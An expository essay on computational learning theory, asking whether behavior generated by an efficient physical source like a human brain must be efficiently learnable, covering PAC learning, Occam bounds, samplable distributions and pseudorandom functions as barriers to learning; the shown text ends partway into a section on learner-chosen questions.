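# Whether data produced by efficient physical processes like brains must be efficiently learnable

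## The question and the terms it needs

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what an algorithm can learn from data, how many examples it needs and how long it takes. Its results usually concern abstract sources of data. The question here is whether data must be easy to learn when it comes from a physical device of limited size and speed, such as a human brain. For example, if an observer records what a person does or says in many situations, could some algorithm use those records to predict, within a reasonable time, what the person will do in new ones?

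A brain is a limited device, but that alone is not known to guarantee that the data it produces can be learned efficiently. Cryptographers write fast programs with short secret keys whose outputs, as far as anyone knows, no fast learner can predict. Whether human behavior resembles the output of such a program depends on facts about people as well as on mathematics.

### Why a bounded brain suggests learnable behavior

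The human brain supports perception, memory, thinking and movement on about 20 watts (Wang 2026, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*). It has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound on its storage of about 5 bits per synapse, or 5 × 10¹⁴ bits in total, which is roughly 60 terabytes. Estimates of speed are cruder. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ceiling of about 10¹⁷ operations per second. If that is right, a person who answers a question in two seconds uses at most 2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

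A brain's output is far smaller than the machinery behind it. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister surveyed information rates in typing, movement, perception and memory, and found about 10 bits per second in all of them, while the cones of a single eye take in about 10⁹. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower figure counts only what changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. At 10 bits per second, eighty years of behavior without sleep would fill about three gigabytes.

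One could argue from these figures that the rule leading from a person's situation to their behavior must be fairly simple, and that another bounded device with enough observations should therefore be able to find it. The rule fits inside a device of known size, which applies it within seconds. A table with an entry for every possible situation would not fit, and a search through astronomically many cases would not finish in time.

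Most of this is sound, but the inference from "a bounded device can apply the rule" to "a bounded device can find the rule" is doubtful. The low output rate does not support that inference, because a single bit can depend on the question in a very complicated way, and a slow source also gives its observer evidence slowly.

### From a physical source to a sampler

In a simple example, an experimenter asks a person, Alice, yes-or-no questions, each written as a string of n bits. Each question is a situation s, Alice's answer is the behavior b, and together they form a situation–behavior pair (s, b). These pairs are drawn from a probability distribution called Alice's behavior distribution. If n is 100, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, about 10³⁰, so some mechanism in Alice's brain must compute the answers instead of looking them up in a table.

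A sampler is a procedure that turns random bits, and possibly a hidden secret, into data. In the example, it uses n random bits to pick a question, applies Alice's rule, and outputs the question with its answer. The sampler is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the data, such as n² or n³. A samplable distribution is one that some efficient sampler produces. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) defines this precisely for a family of distributions Dₙ, one for each size n. The family is samplable if there is a polynomial p and a randomized algorithm A that, given n, always stops within p(n) steps and outputs each string x with probability exactly Dₙ(x).

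In Xiao (2010), *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, the sampler is instead a polynomial-size circuit that takes uniformly random bits as input. This version suits brains fairly well, because a circuit can have constants wired into it. Alice's memories and synaptic strengths are such constants. The observer does not see them, so they correspond to a key in cryptography, which is a hidden constant that determines how a program behaves.

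The extended Church–Turing thesis is the justification for treating Alice as an efficient sampler. The original thesis, from the 1930s, concerns what is computable at all. Copeland and Shagrir point out in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that Church and Turing had in mind a human clerk working by rote, and that the versions about machines and physics came later. The extended thesis adds a claim about speed. As Yao (2003) formulates it in *Classical Physics and the Church–Turing Thesis*, if some hardware device computes a function in time T(n) on inputs of size n, then a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, computes it in time T(n)ᵏ for some fixed k. Later formulations let the Turing machine use random bits, which a sampler needs.

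Alice and the experiment form a physical system, and the pairs are its output. If an ordinary computer with random bits can imitate any physical system with polynomial overhead, it can produce pairs with the same probabilities, so their distribution is samplable. On these grounds, Xiao argues that anyone who may treat the examples as independent draws from one distribution may as well assume that the distribution is samplable. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, likewise hold that, for those who accept the thesis, all distributions that occur in practice are samplable.

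Xiao's proviso that draws are independent may not hold for people, who get tired and remember the experimenter's earlier questions. One remedy is to include this history in the situation s, which makes s longer, but the argument still holds.

Yao regards the thesis as a conjecture about physical laws, which nobody can prove conclusively because any physical law may turn out to be wrong. Yao finds a gap in the usual defense of the thesis even for classical physics. The defense is that a system with well-behaved equations can be simulated numerically, step by step, while a system that behaves violently is too unpredictable to compute anything. Yao replies that a violent system might still have some observable quantities that behave robustly. A spoken "yes", for example, could be robust even if the underlying chemistry is not. But Yao has no realistic classical system that exploits this gap,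 and therefore no counterexample.

Quantum computers are the more serious difficulty. Shor's quantum algorithm factors whole numbers in polynomial time, much faster than any known classical algorithm. In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, Hangleiter (2026) argues that experiments have already outperformed classical computers at a sampling task. In these experiments, a processor of between 53 and 98 qubits runs a random quantum circuit and returns strings of bits with probabilities set by the circuit. Hangleiter knows of a successful classical simulation of only the earliest experiment, from 2019. But fewer than half of the researchers in Hangleiter's informal poll agreed that the field had achieved quantum advantage.

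If Hangleiter is right, we cannot assume that a classical computer can efficiently sample the output of every physical process. This is less of a problem for brains. The assumption still holds for them if an ordinary computer can efficiently imitate everything they do. If brains do exploit quantum effects, we can let both the sampler and the learner be quantum computers and ask the same question.

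### What counts as learning

The standard definition of efficient learning comes from Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, and now goes by the name of PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". It concerns a class F of possible rules. Someone picks a rule f from the class and a distribution D over situations. The learner does not know f. It receives examples, each a situation x drawn from D together with the correct answer f(x), and must output a hypothesis h, a program of its own that answers new situations. Two numbers set the standard: the accuracy ε is the share of mistakes that h may make, and the confidence parameter δ is the probability with which the whole attempt may fail. The requirement is

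Pr[ Pr_{x∼D}[ h(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the chance that h gets a fresh situation from D wrong. The outer probability is over the examples the learner receives and its own coin tosses. The requirement must hold for every rule f in F, every distribution D and every choice of ε and δ. The running time must be polynomial in n, the size of f, 1/ε and 1/δ. Since reading an example takes time, the number of examples is polynomial too. An algorithm that meets these conditions is an efficient learner for F.

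Valiant uses an urn of marbles to show why both allowances are necessary. Suppose the urn holds ten kinds of marble in unknown proportions. By Valiant's bound, about 2,900 draws are enough to find, with 99 percent probability, all the kinds except some that together make up less than 1 percent of the urn. The allowance for error is needed because no modest number of draws can guarantee finding a kind that turns up once in a billion marbles. The allowance for failure is needed because any sample can be unrepresentative.

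Learning succeeds if, for example, everyone in the class answers yes exactly when one particular bit of the question is 1, and people differ only in which bit it is. With n = 100, the learner starts with a list of 100 positions and strikes out each one that disagrees with an answer. A random question eliminates about half of the remaining wrong positions, so after 20 questions the chance that any are left is below 1 in 10,000. The learner does well because the class is tiny and known to the learner in advance.

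Real answers are noisier, since people do not always answer the same question the same way. The usual adjustment is agnostic learning, which requires only that the error of h be within ε of the lowest error achieved by any hypothesis in the class.

Valiant's definition covers every distribution, including those that no efficient sampler could produce. Blanc and colleagues compare it with a version that covers only distributions that can be sampled efficiently. They construct a class of rules that takes exponentially many examples to learn under Valiant's definition, but only polynomially many examples and polynomial time under the restricted version. These rules are complex only on a set of situations that an efficient sampler can hardly reach, apart from a limited number stored in the sampler, and the learner can memorize the frequent ones from the examples. Restricting the source of situations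 therefore makes some learning problems easier, but it does not make all of them easy. Pseudorandom functions, which are fast keyed functions that no efficient test can tell from random ones, are hard to learn even when the situations are uniformly random, and uniformly random situations are easy to sample.

### One brain, or a class of brains

The answer to the question "Is Alice's behavior efficiently learnable?" is trivially yes, because Alice's rule is one fixed function. A program that ignores the examples and outputs that function is fast and satisfies Valiant's formula with no errors. Nobody knows how to write this program, but the definition requires only that a learner exist.

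*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) makes a related point against a claimed proof that no one can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from human data. Guerzhoy notes that a good model exists for any particular computable function. A proof that some distributions are hard to learn does not by itself show whether the distribution of human behavior is one of them. Guerzhoy compares this with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has an assignment that makes it true, which is hard in general even though many particular formulas have a structure that makes them easy.

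Requiring polynomial running time does not fix the problem with the question about Alice. "Polynomial" describes growth as n increases without limit, and a human brain does not grow with n. A program can also store the answers for finitely many values of n, a technique Bogdanov and Trevisan use in one of their proofs.

One way to make the question meaningful is to ask it about a class of possible brains, so that a single learner must succeed with every member. Xiao's example is taste in music. Alice's taste may be very different from Bob's, and the same algorithm should learn either one from pieces of music labeled "pleasing" or "not pleasing". A learner with one answer built in would not succeed with both. But the result depends heavily on which class is chosen. The class might contain every rule that a device with 10¹⁴ adjustable connections could carry out, or only the rules that human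 biology and upbringing actually produce. Results about the wider class need not hold for the narrower one. A learner with a suitable inductive bias, meaning a preference among hypotheses that it has before seeing the data, may do well on people even if it would fail on arbitrary devices of the same size. Guerzhoy also insists on this point.

The alternative is to set concrete limits on the length of the learner's program, the number of pairs, the number of computing steps and the error rate, and ask whether any learner stays within them. Limiting the program to far fewer than 5 × 10¹⁴ bits rules out one that contains a full copy of Alice's brain taking that many bits. It still allows a program that contains a much shorter description of Alice's behavior, if one exists, but in that case the behavior was simple to begin with.

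Concrete budgets are also useful because a polynomial-time method can still be impractical. With n = 100 and 10¹⁷ steps per second, a method that takes n¹⁰ steps would need about 17 minutes, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 400,000 years. A method that takes n³⁰ steps is also polynomial, but at n = 100 it would take far longer than the 2ⁿ method.

### Producing, representing and learning

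Behavior is efficiently produced if an efficient sampler generates situation–behavior pairs with the right probabilities. It is efficiently representable if a small, fast program can take a situation and return the person's behavior, or sample it with the right probabilities when the response is random. It is efficiently learnable if an efficient learner can use the pairs to find a program that predicts well. People who argue from the brain's limited resources often infer one of these properties from another without justifying the step.

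Efficient production does not by itself give efficient representation. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) uses the analogy of an exam. An examiner with limited powers can make up questions together with their answers, although an examinee with the same powers cannot easily find the answers. For instance, the examiner can multiply two large primes and ask for the smaller factor, which the examiner already knows. In Xiao's formal version of the point, even someone who has the complete circuit that generates labeled examples may not know how to label a new one.

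With human behavior this gap is usually narrower. Alice hears a question and then answers it, so her brain, with its memories held fixed, is already a device that maps situations to behavior. The extended Church–Turing thesis implies that an efficient program can compute the same mapping. This argument holds only if the recorded situation includes everything that varied between occasions and affected the answer. Guerzhoy gives the extreme case of a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random symbols used only once. If the pad is missing from the data, no algorithm can predict the output, however much computing power it has. Guerzhoy calls that learning problem neither natural nor interesting. It also differs from the question here, which is whether a learner can efficiently extract the information it needs when the data contain it.

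Efficient representation does not guarantee efficient learning, because knowing that a short program exists doesn't help a learner find it. If Alice's rule depended on a key of 1,000 bits, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate programs, and a learner that tried them one at a time could not finish in any feasible time. It would need a faster method, and the size and speed of Alice's brain do not provide one. Valiant used encryption to illustrate this difficulty in the paper that founded the subject. If an encryption scheme is secure even against an attacker who can choose messages and see how the scheme encodes them, then the attacker cannot feasibly work out a program that computes the encoding, even approximately. The encoding is therefore not learnable, although anyone who holds the key can compute it quickly. Valiant called this evidence circumstantial because it rests on the conjecture that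 such schemes exist.

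## What a bounded source does guarantee: enough information in few examples

Alice's brain has limited storage, so only a limited number of different rules could produce her answers. It follows that once an observer has collected a certain number of answers, any program that fits all of them will, with high probability, also answer most new questions correctly. Learning theorists proved this result in the 1980s and named it after William of Occam, the theologian associated with preferring simple explanations.

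### Counting candidate programs

Let H be a finite set of candidate programs, and suppose for now that one of them gives Alice's answer to every question. The learner sees m independent questions with her answers and outputs any program in H that agrees with all of them. A bad program, one that would get more than a fraction ε of new questions wrong, might still agree with all m answers by luck. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) bounds the probability of this as follows.

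1. Take a single bad program. It agrees with Alice on one random question with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. Since the questions are independent, it agrees with her on all m with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad programs. The probability that at least one of them agrees on all m questions is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
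4. This is at most δ if ln|H| − εm ≤ ln δ. Rearranging gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every program not ruled out by them has an error of at most ε, so the learner may pick any of these programs.

For the rule that reads off one of 100 bits, |H| is 100, and by the Occam bound 185 answers are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Twenty were enough in the earlier calculation because a rule that reads the wrong bit is wrong on half of all questions. The Occam bound is larger because it also has to cover candidates that are wrong on barely more than 5 percent.

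The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. If every candidate is a program of d bits, there are at most 2ᵈ of them, so ln|H| is at most d ln 2, or about 0.69d. The number of examples needed therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the program, even though the number of possible programs grows exponentially.

### The figure for a brain

To apply the bound to Alice, imagine one simulator that works for every human brain and needs only a list of synaptic strengths to imitate a particular person. Then d is the length of that list in bits. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses for the whole brain, and AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* estimates 180 to 320 trillion. At the earlier upper bound of 5 bits per synapse, two hundred trillion synapses make 10¹⁵ bits, a reasonable round number for d.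 With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01,

m ≥ 20 × (0.69 × 10¹⁵ + 4.6) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁶.

The value of d could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. AI Impacts cites guesses about the brain's storage that run from 1 terabyte to 2.5 petabytes, or about 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁶ bits. Counting only synaptic strengths also leaves out the wiring. It takes 37 bits to name one of 86 billion neurons, so a plain list of where 200 trillion synapses lead would add about 7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Any error in d changes m in the same proportion. The choice of δ hardly matters, because it accounts for only 92 of the examples, and lowering the failure probability to one in a billion would raise that to 414.

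About 10¹⁶ examples is polynomial in d, but far more than anyone could collect from Alice. If she answered a question every two seconds for eighty years without sleep, she would give about 1.3 billion answers, and reaching the bound would take 11 million such lifetimes. The bound would guarantee that one lifetime of answers is enough only if d were at most about 9 × 10⁷ bits, or 11 megabytes. A shorter description of a person, perhaps one that starts from the genome, would reduce the requirement accordingly.

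Still, the guarantee is strong. If each question is 100 bits long, a sample of 1.4 × 10¹⁶ questions covers only about one in a hundred trillion of the possible questions. If a separate coin toss had determined each of Alice's answers, the sample would reveal nothing about her other answers. But because her rule fits into 10¹⁵ bits, the sample contains enough information to predict 95 percent of her answers to new questions.

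Fewer examples than the bound gives may also be enough, since many settings of the synapses presumably lead to the same behavior. But a bound that covers every rule a d-bit device could carry out cannot be much lower. Such a device could use its memory as a table of yes-or-no answers to d questions. If the experimenter picks from these questions uniformly at random, the learner can only guess the answers it has not seen. To get the error down to 5 percent, it must see about 90 percent of the table, which takes around 2.3d examples, or 2.3 × 10¹⁵.

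The learner's program need not be the one in Alice's brain, or even the same kind of program. If the learner searches among programs ten times as long, it needs ten times as many examples. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* shows that the program can grow with the number of examples, as long as it grows more slowly than the data. If its length were d√m, for instance, the number of examples required would be roughly the square of the original number. A program that stores all m examples fits them perfectly, but its length grows as fast as the data, so the bound gives no guarantee about its answers to new questions.

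Goldberg and colleagues present a similar bound, of order d/(ε²δ), for sources that, like people, are partly random and depend on their own history. The bound applies to an idealized predictor that no computer can run exactly.

### Enough data does not mean enough time

The derivation holds however the learner finds a program that fits. The obvious method is to try every program in H, but for d = 10¹⁵ the number of programs has about 300 trillion digits. Even for tiny devices, this search takes far more steps than the number of examples needed. If Alice's rule took only 100 bits to write down, 1,479 answers would be enough for the same accuracy and confidence, but trying all 2¹⁰⁰ programs, at one per step, would take the 400,000 years calculated earlier.

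Goldberg and colleagues call the missing procedure a consistent hypothesis finder. It takes a labeled sample and returns a program in H that agrees with every label in the sample. If the finder runs in polynomial time and the programs it returns are short and fast, then it is an efficient learner by the Occam bound.

For some enormous classes of rules, a learner can efficiently find a rule that fits the answers. Suppose Alice gives each bit of the question a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are 1, and says yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Each of her answers is then a linear inequality in the unknown weights, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities in polynomial time. There are up to about 2^(n²) such rules, so for n = 100 the bound says that roughly 139,000 answers are enough. The learner can find a fitting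 rule from these answers without checking each of the roughly 2^10,000 candidates.

With a simpler class of rules, a learner can use more data to save computing time. Suppose Alice says yes exactly when certain bits have certain values. Kearns and Vazirani's method starts with all 2n conditions ("bit 7 is 1", "bit 7 is 0" and so on) and crosses out every condition that fails on a question to which she said yes. A rule that requires all the remaining conditions always fits the data. There are 3ⁿ such rules, so for n = 100 the learner needs 2,290 answers.

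If only three bits matter, the learner could manage with 374 answers, provided it finds a rule with at most three conditions that fits them. It can find one by trying every such rule, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of relevant bits grows. Finding the shortest rule that fits is NP-hard in general, which means at least as hard as satisfiability. Kearns and Vazirani therefore use a fast method that finds a somewhat longer rule and needs somewhat more data.

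When a rule fits in a small circuit, the data contain enough information to learn it and any one candidate can be checked against them quickly, so the only difficulty is finding a candidate that fits. Blanc and colleagues recall Valiant's observation that if a fast randomized algorithm could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check (RP = NP), then every class of polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for finding unrestricted circuits that fit the data, and common cryptographic conjectures imply that none exists.

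The same gap appears when the task is to produce new examples instead of labeling them. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies a learner that sees random members of an unknown set, such as the set of valid Python programs, and must build a sampler whose output is close to uniform over that set. A modest number of examples is enough if the learner may take exponential time. But the paper describes a class for which no polynomial-time learner succeeds, even though finding a rule that fits labeled data is easy for that class. This result assumes secure digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce.

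### When the questions also come from an efficient source

The Occam bound restricts only Alice's rule and holds for every distribution of questions. In practice the questions also come from a physical source, and when that source is efficient, the class of rules that Blanc and colleagues constructed is far easier to learn. Their construction relies on what they call evasive sets.

An evasive set E is a large set of strings that efficient samplers almost entirely miss. A circuit of size s can store about s/n members of E and output only those, so Blanc and colleagues ignore a limited number of members in their definition. A distribution (ε, k)-misses E if, once some k strings are removed, it gives the rest of E a total probability below ε. The set (ε, k)-evades samplers of size s if every distribution that a circuit of size s can generate (ε, k)-misses it.

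They prove that such sets exist by choosing E at random, including each string with a small probability. For any one distribution, at most k strings have probability 1/k or more, and the definition allows their removal. Each remaining string has probability below 1/k, so the chance that a random E contains a share ε of the total probability is at most e^(−εk/6). There are s^(n+s) circuits of size s, up to a constant factor in the exponent. If k is of order (s log s)/ε, the failure probabilities for all the circuits add up to less than 1, so some set E evades them all. The Occam bound also adds up small failure probabilities, but over candidate rules instead of sampling circuits.

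The class consists of every rule that answers "no" outside E and anything at all inside it. Under Valiant's definition, the questions may all come from E, which makes learning as hard as filling in a table with one independent entry for each member of E. For n = 100, E can have 2⁵⁰ members, about 10¹⁵, and in general the number of examples required grows exponentially with n.

If the questions come from a sampler of size s, a learner can succeed by simply memorizing the examples and answering "no" to everything else. It errs only on members of E that it has not seen. Those outside the k most probable contribute less than ε to its error. After m examples, a member with probability p contributes at most p · e^(−pm) to the expected error, which is never more than 1/(em), so the k most probable together contribute at most k/(em). With m = k/ε, the expected error is at most about 1.37ε. This takes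 on the order of (s log s)/ε² examples and polynomial time.

This result has little bearing on brains, because most of the rules in the class need exponentially large circuits. This limitation is unavoidable, since the Occam bound shows that any class of small circuits is learnable from a modest number of examples under every distribution. For such classes, only the running time can be improved.

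Blanc and colleagues do find a gain in running time, under two unproved assumptions. One is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The other is that some evasive set E is explicit, meaning that a small circuit can recognize its members although no small circuit can sample them well. The new class consists of fast-to-compute rules that apply a pseudorandom function inside E and answer "no" outside it. Memorizing still works if the questions come from an efficient sampler, but if they are drawn uniformly from E, learning takes more than polynomial time, because a fast learner would break the pseudorandom function.

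The second assumption is new and would be hard to prove, since it implies P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, a known algorithm could sample almost evenly from any set that a small circuit recognizes, so no explicit set would be evasive. As evidence for the assumption, Blanc and colleagues prove that it holds in a model where every program can consult the same random function.

The number of examples needed can also depend sharply on the sampler's size. For every s of at least n, Blanc and colleagues construct a class that is learnable from polynomially many examples when the sampler has size s, but needs exponentially many when the sampler is larger by a factor of about n log s. Both samplers may be efficient, so knowing that the questions have an efficient source does not guarantee that such a class can be learned from polynomially many examples.

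Blanc and colleagues regard samplability as a minimum requirement for real-world distributions, not a full description of them. They suggest that some hardness results in learning theory are too pessimistic, because the hard cases may be so difficult to generate that they do not occur in practice. They also call for a better account of what other structure real distributions have. This matters for Alice because the limits on her brain and on the source of her questions cap how much there is to learn and rule out some hard cases, but do not give the learner a fast way to find a program that fits the data.

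## How an efficient source can defeat every efficient learner

Turing (1950) described a small program on a computer in Manchester that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number. He used the example to answer some critics who held that humans cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person does. Turing argued that failing to find laws of behavior would not show that there are none, because observers could fail in the same way with a small machine that certainly follows laws.

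Turing did not explain how the program worked or why prediction had to fail. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) opens with Turing's challenge and shows how to write such programs. It builds them from a simpler device, a pseudorandom generator, and proves that anyone who can predict such a program's output can also break the generator.

### Stretching a short random seed

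A pseudorandom generator is a fast deterministic procedure G that turns a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no fast test can tell from random. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has 256, G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings of that length. A test with unlimited time could therefore run G on every seed and check whether a given string appears, so the definition covers only tests of limited size.

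Such a test, or distinguisher, is a circuit D that reads a string and outputs 1 or 0. In the version that Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, use, G is (t, ε)-pseudorandom if every distinguisher with at most t gates satisfies

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where s is a random seed of n bits and r is a random string of 2n bits. The usual minimum requirement is that when t grows polynomially in n, ε eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. Nobody has proved that any generator meets this requirement, but some do if one-way functions exist.

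A pseudorandom generator's output must not only look irregular but also be hard to predict. One familiar way to produce random-looking numbers is to multiply the last number by a constant, add a second constant and keep the remainder after division by a third. The resulting sequence shares many statistical properties with random numbers, but Goldreich and colleagues note that an observer can easily compute the next number from the earlier ones, even without knowing the constants. Yao proved that if no fast algorithm can guess the next bit of the output from the preceding bits noticeably better than chance, then no fast test can distinguish the output from random bits.

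### A keyed function in the form of a tree

A generator produces one string of fixed length, whereas Alice must be able to answer any question. A pseudorandom function makes this possible with a short key s and a fast procedure that computes the answer F_s(x) to any question x of k bits. The distinguisher now has access to a function and may request its value on any inputs it likes. It must decide whether the function is F_s with a random key, or a function R chosen at random from all functions with the same inputs and outputs. The requirement is

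|Pr[D with access to F_s outputs 1] − Pr[D with access to R outputs 1]| ≤ ε

for every D of limited size. The first probability is an average over all keys. As Bogdanov and Rosen point out, the requirement makes no sense for one fixed function, because a distinguisher could simply contain a copy of it.

It is hard to be fast and random-looking at once. If someone picked 2ⁿ functions at random and numbered them, a randomly chosen member would almost certainly look random to every fast test, but no small circuit could compute it. The tree of Goldreich and colleagues has both properties. Write G₀(v) for the first half of G's output on the string v, and G₁(v) for the second half. The key s is at the root of a binary tree. Below each string v, the left branch leads to G₀(v) and the right branch to G₁(v). The bits of the question give the route, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and the string at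 the end is the answer:

F_s(x₁x₂…x_k) = G_{x_k}(… G_{x₂}(G_{x₁}(s)) …).

For the question 010, the computation takes three steps.

1. The first bit is 0, so run G on the key s and keep the first half, a = G₀(s).
2. The second bit is 1, so run G on a and keep the second half, b = G₁(a).
3. The third bit is 0, so run G on b and keep the first half, G₀(b).

The answer is G₀(G₁(G₀(s))). In a toy example with two-bit seeds, the generator maps 00 to 1001, 01 to 1100, 10 to 0111 and 11 to 0010, and the key is 01. The first step gives 1100, whose first half is 11. The second gives 0010, whose second half is 10. The third gives 0111, whose first half, 01, is the answer. If Alice needs to say only yes or no, she can use the first bit of the answer, 0, to mean "no". This toy offers no protection, since an observer could quickly try all four keys.

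The computation does not evaluate the other seven leaves of the tree. For a 128-bit question, it runs G 128 times, although the tree has 2¹²⁸ leaves.

### Why fast tests cannot detect the tree

The proof changes the tree into a random function one level at a time. Goldreich and colleagues define k + 1 trees, numbered 0 to k. In tree i, independent random strings fill level i, and G computes everything below that level. Tree 0 has a random string only at the root, so it is the keyed function F_s. Tree k has a random string at every leaf, so it is a random function.

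Suppose a test outputs 1 more often on tree 0 than on tree k, by a margin Δ. This margin is the sum of the changes over the k steps from one tree to the next, so at least one step, from some tree i to tree i + 1, must contribute Δ/k or more. These two trees differ only in the source of the strings at level i + 1. Each pair of neighboring strings there is the output of G on a random seed in tree i, but a random string of 2n bits in tree i + 1. The test therefore distinguishes outputs of G from random strings, which the definition of a generator rules out.

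A test that asks q questions reaches at most q strings on any level of such a tree, so a simulation can fill these in as the questions arrive, without writing out the whole level, which would be infeasible. A test can tell q outputs of G from q random strings with a margin of at most qε. Over the tree's k levels, the margin is therefore at most kqε, if the tests are somewhat smaller than those that G withstands. With k = 128 and q = 2³⁰ (about a billion questions), this is 2³⁷ε. If no feasible test has a margin above 2⁻⁸⁰ against G, none has a margin above 2⁻⁴³ against the tree.

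### Turning a learner into a distinguisher

Let f_s(x), the first bit of F_s(x), be Alice's answer to a question x. Suppose an efficient learner L, given q random questions with her answers, could predict her answer to a fresh random question correctly with probability ½ + γ, averaged over the keys. We could then use L to build a distinguisher D, which has access to a function f that is either f_s for a random key s or a truly random function with one-bit answers.

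1. D draws q + 1 random questions and obtains the value of f on each.
2. It gives L the first q questions with their answers.
3. It runs L's prediction on the last question, x*.
4. It outputs 1 if the prediction equals f(x*), and 0 otherwise.

If f is the keyed function, D outputs 1 with probability ½ + γ. If f is random, then unless x* repeats an earlier question, f(x*) is a random bit independent of L's examples, and the prediction is right with probability exactly ½. With 128-bit questions and a billion examples, the probability of a repeat is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. D's margin is therefore almost exactly γ, and D takes little more time than L. If L is fast and γ is larger than some 1/p(n), the keyed function is not pseudorandom. So no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function noticeably better than chance.

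A learner that met Valiant's requirement with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 would be right on at least 94 percent of fresh questions, so γ would be about 0.44. But the argument also excludes a learner that is right only 51 percent of the time. D could test the learner's predictions on 40,000 fresh questions. If the answers were random, a score of 51 percent would be four standard deviations above chance.

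The form of the learner's hypothesis makes no difference, because D uses only its predictions. This matters because some learning problems are hard only when the hypothesis must take a particular form. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, by Kearns and Valiant, gives the example of rules that are true when either of two lists of conditions holds. Learning such a rule from examples is NP-hard if the hypothesis must be written as two lists, but can be done in polynomial time if another form is allowed. Valiant had already linked secure encryption to unlearnable functions in 1984. Kearns and Valiant credit Goldreich and colleagues with the first hardness result that holds for every form of hypothesis that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. If one-way functions exist, then for some polynomial p, no efficient learner can learn the class of circuits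 with at most p(n) gates.

Kearns and Valiant obtained similar results for much weaker devices, including Boolean formulas and finite automata, by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key encryption, the recipient publishes a program for a function f that is easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret "trapdoor". An eavesdropper can choose as many messages x as they like, compute y = f(x) for each, and so obtain examples (y, x) of the decoding function. A small circuit containing the trapdoor decodes every message, so an efficient learner for such circuits would let the eavesdropper read other people's messages. These results rest on specific assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring certain large numbers, and they too rule out even learners that do only slightly better than guessing.

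Because of this connection, Bogdanov and Rosen see every learning algorithm as a potential attack on pseudorandom functions. When an algorithm is claimed to learn some class of rules, they recommend trying it on the candidate pseudorandom functions in that class.

### A key of 128 bits

Suppose Alice has a 128-bit key and answers yes or no to 128-bit questions. The observer records her answers to 160 different random questions. At one answer every two seconds, this takes a little over five minutes.

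The correct key fits all 160 answers. A wrong key gives answers that should match hers about as often as coin tosses would, so it fits all of them with probability about 2⁻¹⁶⁰. There are 2¹²⁸ − 1 wrong keys. The expected number that fit is therefore

(2¹²⁸ − 1) × 2⁻¹⁶⁰ ≈ 2⁻³²,

or about one in four billion. The records almost certainly identify the key, and the key determines her answer to every other question.

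The estimate treats wrong keys as independent sources of coin tosses, which is reasonable for a well-designed function but does not follow from the definition. The Occam bound does not need this assumption. With 2¹²⁸ candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it shows that 1,867 answers are enough. Alice could supply that many in about an hour, so lack of information is not the obstacle under either calculation.

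To use the information, the observer must find the key among about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ keys per second would take about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average, the search would take half that long. Alice, who has the key, runs the generator 128 times per answer. If each run took 10,000 elementary operations, an answer would take about 1.3 million, far below the ceiling of 2 × 10¹⁷ operations for two seconds of brain activity.

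More records would not help much, because the first 160 answers already contain almost all the information needed to identify the key.

The number of keys does not by itself make the problem hard, since linear programming can handle far more candidates when Alice's rule is a weighted sum. Pseudorandomness is the assumption that no feasible shortcut exists here. By the reduction from learning to distinguishing, this assumption also rules out methods that predict answers without finding the key. Engineers routinely rely on such assumptions. AES, a widely used encryption standard, has a version with 128-bit keys and inputs, and Bogdanov and Rosen report that a closely related form of pseudorandomness was a criterion in its design. The first bit of AES's output is a practical candidate for Alice's rule.

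### When the learner chooses the questions

An observer might do better by choosing which questions to ask Alice instead of waiting for random ones. This often works for simple rules. For example, if Alice always answers with the bit at one fixed position in a 100-bit question, an observer can find that position in seven questions by setting half of the remaining candidate positions to 1 and the other half to 0 each time.

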